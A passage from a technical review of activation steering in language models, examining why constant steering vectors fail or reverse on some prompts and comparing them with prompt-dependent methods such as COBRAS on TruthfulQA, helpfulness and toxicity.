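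*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests one way to test whether vectors depend on abilities that earlier training has built. The base version of Gemma 3 27B could not distinguish trials with an injected concept from trials without one. It reported an injected thought in about 40% of the trials with a concept and 42.3% of those without. If a trained bias let the base model distinguish them reliably too, its original failure would not show that it lacked the ability. If no bias could do this, that would support the view that vectors depend on abilities from earlier training.

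A more demanding test would be to invent thousands of words, assign "yes" or "no" to each at random, and train a single vector to make the model give the assigned labels. No existing ability would favour one set of labels over another, so a vector that could only select abilities should fail after very few words. The number of words the trained vector could handle, compared with the number for LoRA adapters of different ranks, would measure how much new information a constant can add to a frozen model.

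## Why the same vector fails or reverses on some prompts

A constant vector that produces a behaviour on average often does nothing on a particular prompt or pushes the model the wrong way. Some feature of the prompt must cause this variation, because the model computes the same logits whenever it is given the same prompt and vector. That feature may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

### Measuring the effect on each prompt

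*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive vectors on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question offers two answers, A and B, one of which matches the target behaviour. For example, a question about short-sightedness might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

They added the vector at the last token of each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and at each strength recorded the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other. They fitted a straight line to the seven values and called its slope the steerability. If the slope is 2, raising the strength by 1 raises the log-odds of the matching answer by about 2. If the slope is negative, raising the strength makes the behaviour less likely.

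Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. On several datasets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the slopes formed a single cluster. For harder ones, such as preferring immediate rewards, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

### A preference for one answer letter

We would expect two clusters of effects if the vector favours a letter. Tan and colleagues randomized which letter stood for the matching answer, so the matching answer is A on about half the questions and B on the rest. Suppose the vector raises the log-odds of the matching answer by b and the log-odds of A over B by k. The total effect is b + k when A matches and b − k when B matches. With b = 1 and k = 2, the effects are 3 and −1, so the vector makes the matching answer less likely on about half the questions, although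 its average effect is positive.

The desired token changes between questions, so a constant shift in the logits would have the wrong sign on half of them. A dataset where steering fails half the time may therefore fit the constant-bias explanation quite well.

The datasets where steering works fit this explanation less well. Steering changes the log-odds of A against B by k + b on the half of the questions where A matches the behaviour, and by k − b on the half where B does. The constant part, k, does not help produce the behaviour. The useful part, b, changes sign with the prompt, so the model has to determine from the question which letter matches, much as it had to determine the in-character answer in the persona experiment.

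Tan and colleagues found such letter preferences, which differed between datasets. In some datasets the two options were "Yes" and "No", and the vectors tended to work better when "Yes" was the matching answer. This preference can't come from a constant shift between A and B, because the model has to look up which letter stands for "Yes". Together, the two preferences can produce other proportions of failure. If b is 1 and each preference adds or subtracts 0.8, the effects on four equally common kinds of question are 2.6, 1, 1 and −0.6, so the effect has the wrong sign on a quarter of the questions.

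Balancing the answer letters in the training data did not remove the preferences for particular letters. These preferences explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets but little of it on others, so much of the variation must have other causes, which are hard to identify in a multiple-choice format.

### What predicts reliable steering

How easily a behaviour can be steered seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Across datasets, steerability in the Llama and Qwen models had a rank correlation of 0.77. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, looks for the reason in the activations used to compute the vector. It extends a shorter paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

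Braun used 36 of the datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. For each one, he built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The vector had the opposite of its intended effect on 3% to 50% of the test questions, depending on the dataset.

Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so when they point in different directions, they partly cancel and the vector is much shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest.

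We can convert these ratios into cosines. If every difference has length L, the mean cosine between the differences and their average s is ‖s‖/L, which is about 0.5 for the easiest datasets and less than 0.25 for the hardest. The common direction therefore accounts for about 25% of the differences' squared length in the easiest datasets and at most about 6% in the hardest. So even where steering works well, the vector captures only a small part of what distinguishes the two answers.

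The lengths of the differences varied by a similar proportion in easy and hard datasets, so Braun attributes the failures to the direction of the differences, not their length. He concludes that a constant offset is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent along one direction.

The answer letters could also explain the disagreement. Braun's standard method records activations at the answer token, so each difference also includes the difference between A and B, whose sign depends on which letter matches the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour contributes the same vector of length 1 to every difference, and the letters contribute a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. Each difference then has length √5, while the average has length 1 because the letter vectors cancel, giving a ratio of about 2.2. If the letter vector has length 4, the ratio is about 4.1. These ratios are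 close to the measured ones, even though the behaviour in this example has a single direction.

Braun also tried six other ways of building the vectors, which added instructions, worked examples or both. Some of these made the differences agree much more closely. With instructions and no answer letter, a vector built from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from the full set. But no method was consistently better at steering, and the vectors still moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way.

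Greater agreement is therefore not enough to make steering reliable. Instructions may increase agreement simply because every pair for a behaviour contains the same instructions, so the increase is weak evidence of how the model represents the behaviour in the test questions. Braun describes his evidence as correlational.

His other predictor was how well the matching and non-matching activations separate along the vector. In the hardest datasets, the two groups overlapped considerably. Two standard classifiers found directions with little or no overlap, but this is weak evidence that a better constant vector exists. The classifiers separated 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and with so many dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if we assign their labels at random.

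### Matching failures to mechanisms

Most failures seem to depend on how the vector and the prompt interact. If the prompt alone caused them, different vectors for the same behaviour should fail on the same prompts. Braun's seven kinds of vector mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, but their results matched much less on individual questions. The effects of vectors built from five worked examples were negatively correlated with those of many others.

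This makes the length of the residual stream an unlikely main cause, since a longer activation reduces the relative size of every added vector. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured this length at the last token of TruthfulQA questions. In four models, its standard deviation was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean. Even at 7.3%, an activation two standard deviations longer than the mean would reduce a small vector's relative size by only about 13%. Differences in length may matter more between tokens or between very different kinds of prompt.

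A saturated output can't explain the negative slopes either, because those slopes measure changes in logits. It can explain why a model's answer stays the same, as in the persona experiment by Bigelow and colleagues.

Luo and colleagues found more direct evidence that attention can cause failures. When they removed the parts of a vector that drew attention away from important tokens, most of the false claims about missing information disappeared. A vector that works by selecting something from the prompt should also fail when the prompt doesn't contain it. Steering queries works better when TruthfulQA supplies the possible answers, which is consistent with this, but the comparison is between formats and doesn't isolate the effect of the missing information.

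Neurons could cause both failures and reversals, depending on which ones the prompt has switched on. This can't be tested with the measurements of logits and layer-13 activations. One could test it by taking questions on which the vector has the opposite of its intended effect and applying the vector while holding the MLP gates at their unsteered values. If the effect then went in the intended direction, the vector's changes to the gates would have caused the reversal. If the effect stayed reversed, the cause could still be the gates that the prompt had already opened, or attention.

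The remaining explanation is that a concept has different directions in different contexts. This would explain the disagreement Braun found, but so would the answer letters. A sharper test would build one vector per topic from open-ended questions and apply each vector to every topic. If each vector worked well only on its own topic, and the vectors differed mainly in direction, that would be much stronger evidence that a concept's direction depends on context.

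### A reasoning model that did not respond

A kind of vector that works in one model can also fail in a closely related one. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained to reason at length before answering. Their benchmark has 470 items that test for cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates, and each item has a tempting wrong answer.

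Researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from before the answer begins and used its direction as a constant steering vector. On the three categories where the models were most vulnerable, changing the strength from 5 to −5 steadily raised the instruct model's rate of tempting answers from 31% to 69%. In the reasoning model, they tried four layers, including the one where the classifier worked best. At layer 31, the rate varied by only 5 percentage points over the whole range of strengths, with no consistent trend.

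The classifier could still distinguish the two kinds of item in the reasoning model, so a direction can be readable from the activations without being useful for steering. A lack of errors to change is unlikely to explain the result, since the reasoning model was still highly vulnerable on two of the three categories.

Both models received the same range of strengths, so the vector may have been too weak for this one. In a separate test where Liu and Sreedhar steered only the final answer, the vector barely changed the model's predictions on the prompt, which makes weakness plausible there. The model may instead recover from the vector's effect during its long reasoning. A linear classifier also separated the items better at some stages of the reasoning than at others, so one direction may not suit every stage.

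Liu and Sreedhar limit their claim to this kind of vector at these strengths. Reasoning models can respond to other constant vectors, such as the one that makes a reasoning model backtrack. But success in one model is weak evidence that a method will work in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models, and the results varied substantially.

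### Making the vector depend on the prompt

If the right push differs between prompts, an obvious remedy is to compute it from the prompt. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that adding a constant ignores variation between inputs and can distort useful directions. Their method changes at most 100 individual entries of the activations and replaces each chosen entry x by

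x + γx

where γ is fixed for that entry. With γ = 0.5, the method adds 1 when x is 2, subtracts 0.5 when x is −1 and does nothing when x is 0.

In a pilot test on yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 70.5% correctly without steering. Adding a constant vector to selected attention heads raised this to 71.6%, and an existing adaptive method raised it to 73.7%. Steering a single entry of one head reached 74.5%, but this was the best of about 32 entries the researchers tried, so part of its advantage may be luck. The comparison also changes both which entries are steered and how the steering is computed, so it does not show how much adapting to the prompt contributes.

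Dalili and colleagues adapt both direction and strength. Their method, COBRAS, stores activations from examples with and without the desired behaviour. For each new activation, it computes a direction towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones. It then multiplies the strength by

1 / (1 + e^(2κc))

where c is the cosine between the activation and the average desired direction, and κ sets how sharply the strength responds. With κ = 2, the factor is 0.88 at c = −0.5 and 0.12 at c = 0.5, so the method pushes less when the activation already points the desired way.

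COBRAS also has a gate that weakens or stops steering when a prompt is unlike the stored examples. The gate ranks the prompt among a set of reference prompts by how well the examples cover each one. With a threshold of 90%, a prompt covered less well than 95% of the reference prompts gets half the usual steering strength, and one covered less well than all of them gets none.

Gains from adapting the strength would be consistent with the constant-bias explanation, because prompts need different strengths even when the vector shifts the logits equally on all of them. Gains from adapting the direction would be stronger evidence against it. COBRAS changes both at once, so its overall results can't separate the two effects.

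### How much of the gain a constant vector achieves

Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS with several other methods on the same tasks. Three of these add constant vectors: representation engineering, inference-time intervention (which steers selected attention heads) and contrastive activation addition. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the gain from contrastive activation addition as a share of the gain from COBRAS.

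| Model | No steering | Representation engineering | Inference-time intervention | Contrastive vector | COBRAS | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 36.1 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 43.9 | 53.6 | 61.0 | 68.1 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 59% |

On this task, choosing a better constant vector closes much of the gap with COBRAS, an adaptive method. In Llama, the best constant method scores 17 points above the worst, and COBRAS scores 7 points above the best. In Falcon and Qwen, COBRAS leads by only 2 to 2.5 points, while the contrastive vector's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.1 points between runs. The contrastive vector did better than SphericalSteer, another adaptive method, in Mistral and Qwen. None of these constant vectors was trained by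 gradient descent, and training one that way might narrow the gap further.

The results for helpfulness are less favourable to constant vectors. The score is how often a reward model preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one, so 50% means no improvement. The contrastive vector scored between 49.9% and 50.9% in three of the four models, and 53.7% in Mistral. COBRAS scored between 51.9% and 59.7%. Helpful answers to different requests may have little in common, so we might expect a single direction to work less well for helpfulness than for truthfulness.

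The contrastive vector reduced toxicity nearly as much as COBRAS in Qwen (from 0.194 without steering to 0.119, compared with 0.114 for COBRAS) but much less in Mistral and Llama. In Falcon it reduced toxicity further than COBRAS did, to 0.076 compared with 0.138, but the text became much less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, was 75.6, compared with 15.3 for COBRAS. Stronger steering can therefore improve a constant vector's score on the target measure while damaging the text.

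A gate can also make a constant vector safer to use. Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate to four steering methods in Llama, including the contrastive vector. The gate weakens steering when the prompt is far from the stored undesired examples. With it, all four methods stayed close to the unsteered model's accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge. Their TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Choosing when to add the vector can thus prevent much of the harm on unrelated tasks, without changing the vector's direction.

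But such a gate only multiplies the vector by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't reverse a push in the wrong direction. It also leaves steering at or near full strength on prompts like the stored examples, and Tan and colleagues found many of the reversals on such prompts. An adaptive direction could in principle correct these reversals, but we can't tell from average scores whether COBRAS does. One could test this by measuring the change in log-odds on each question under both methods, then counting the questions that the constant vector moves the wrong way and COBRAS moves the right way.
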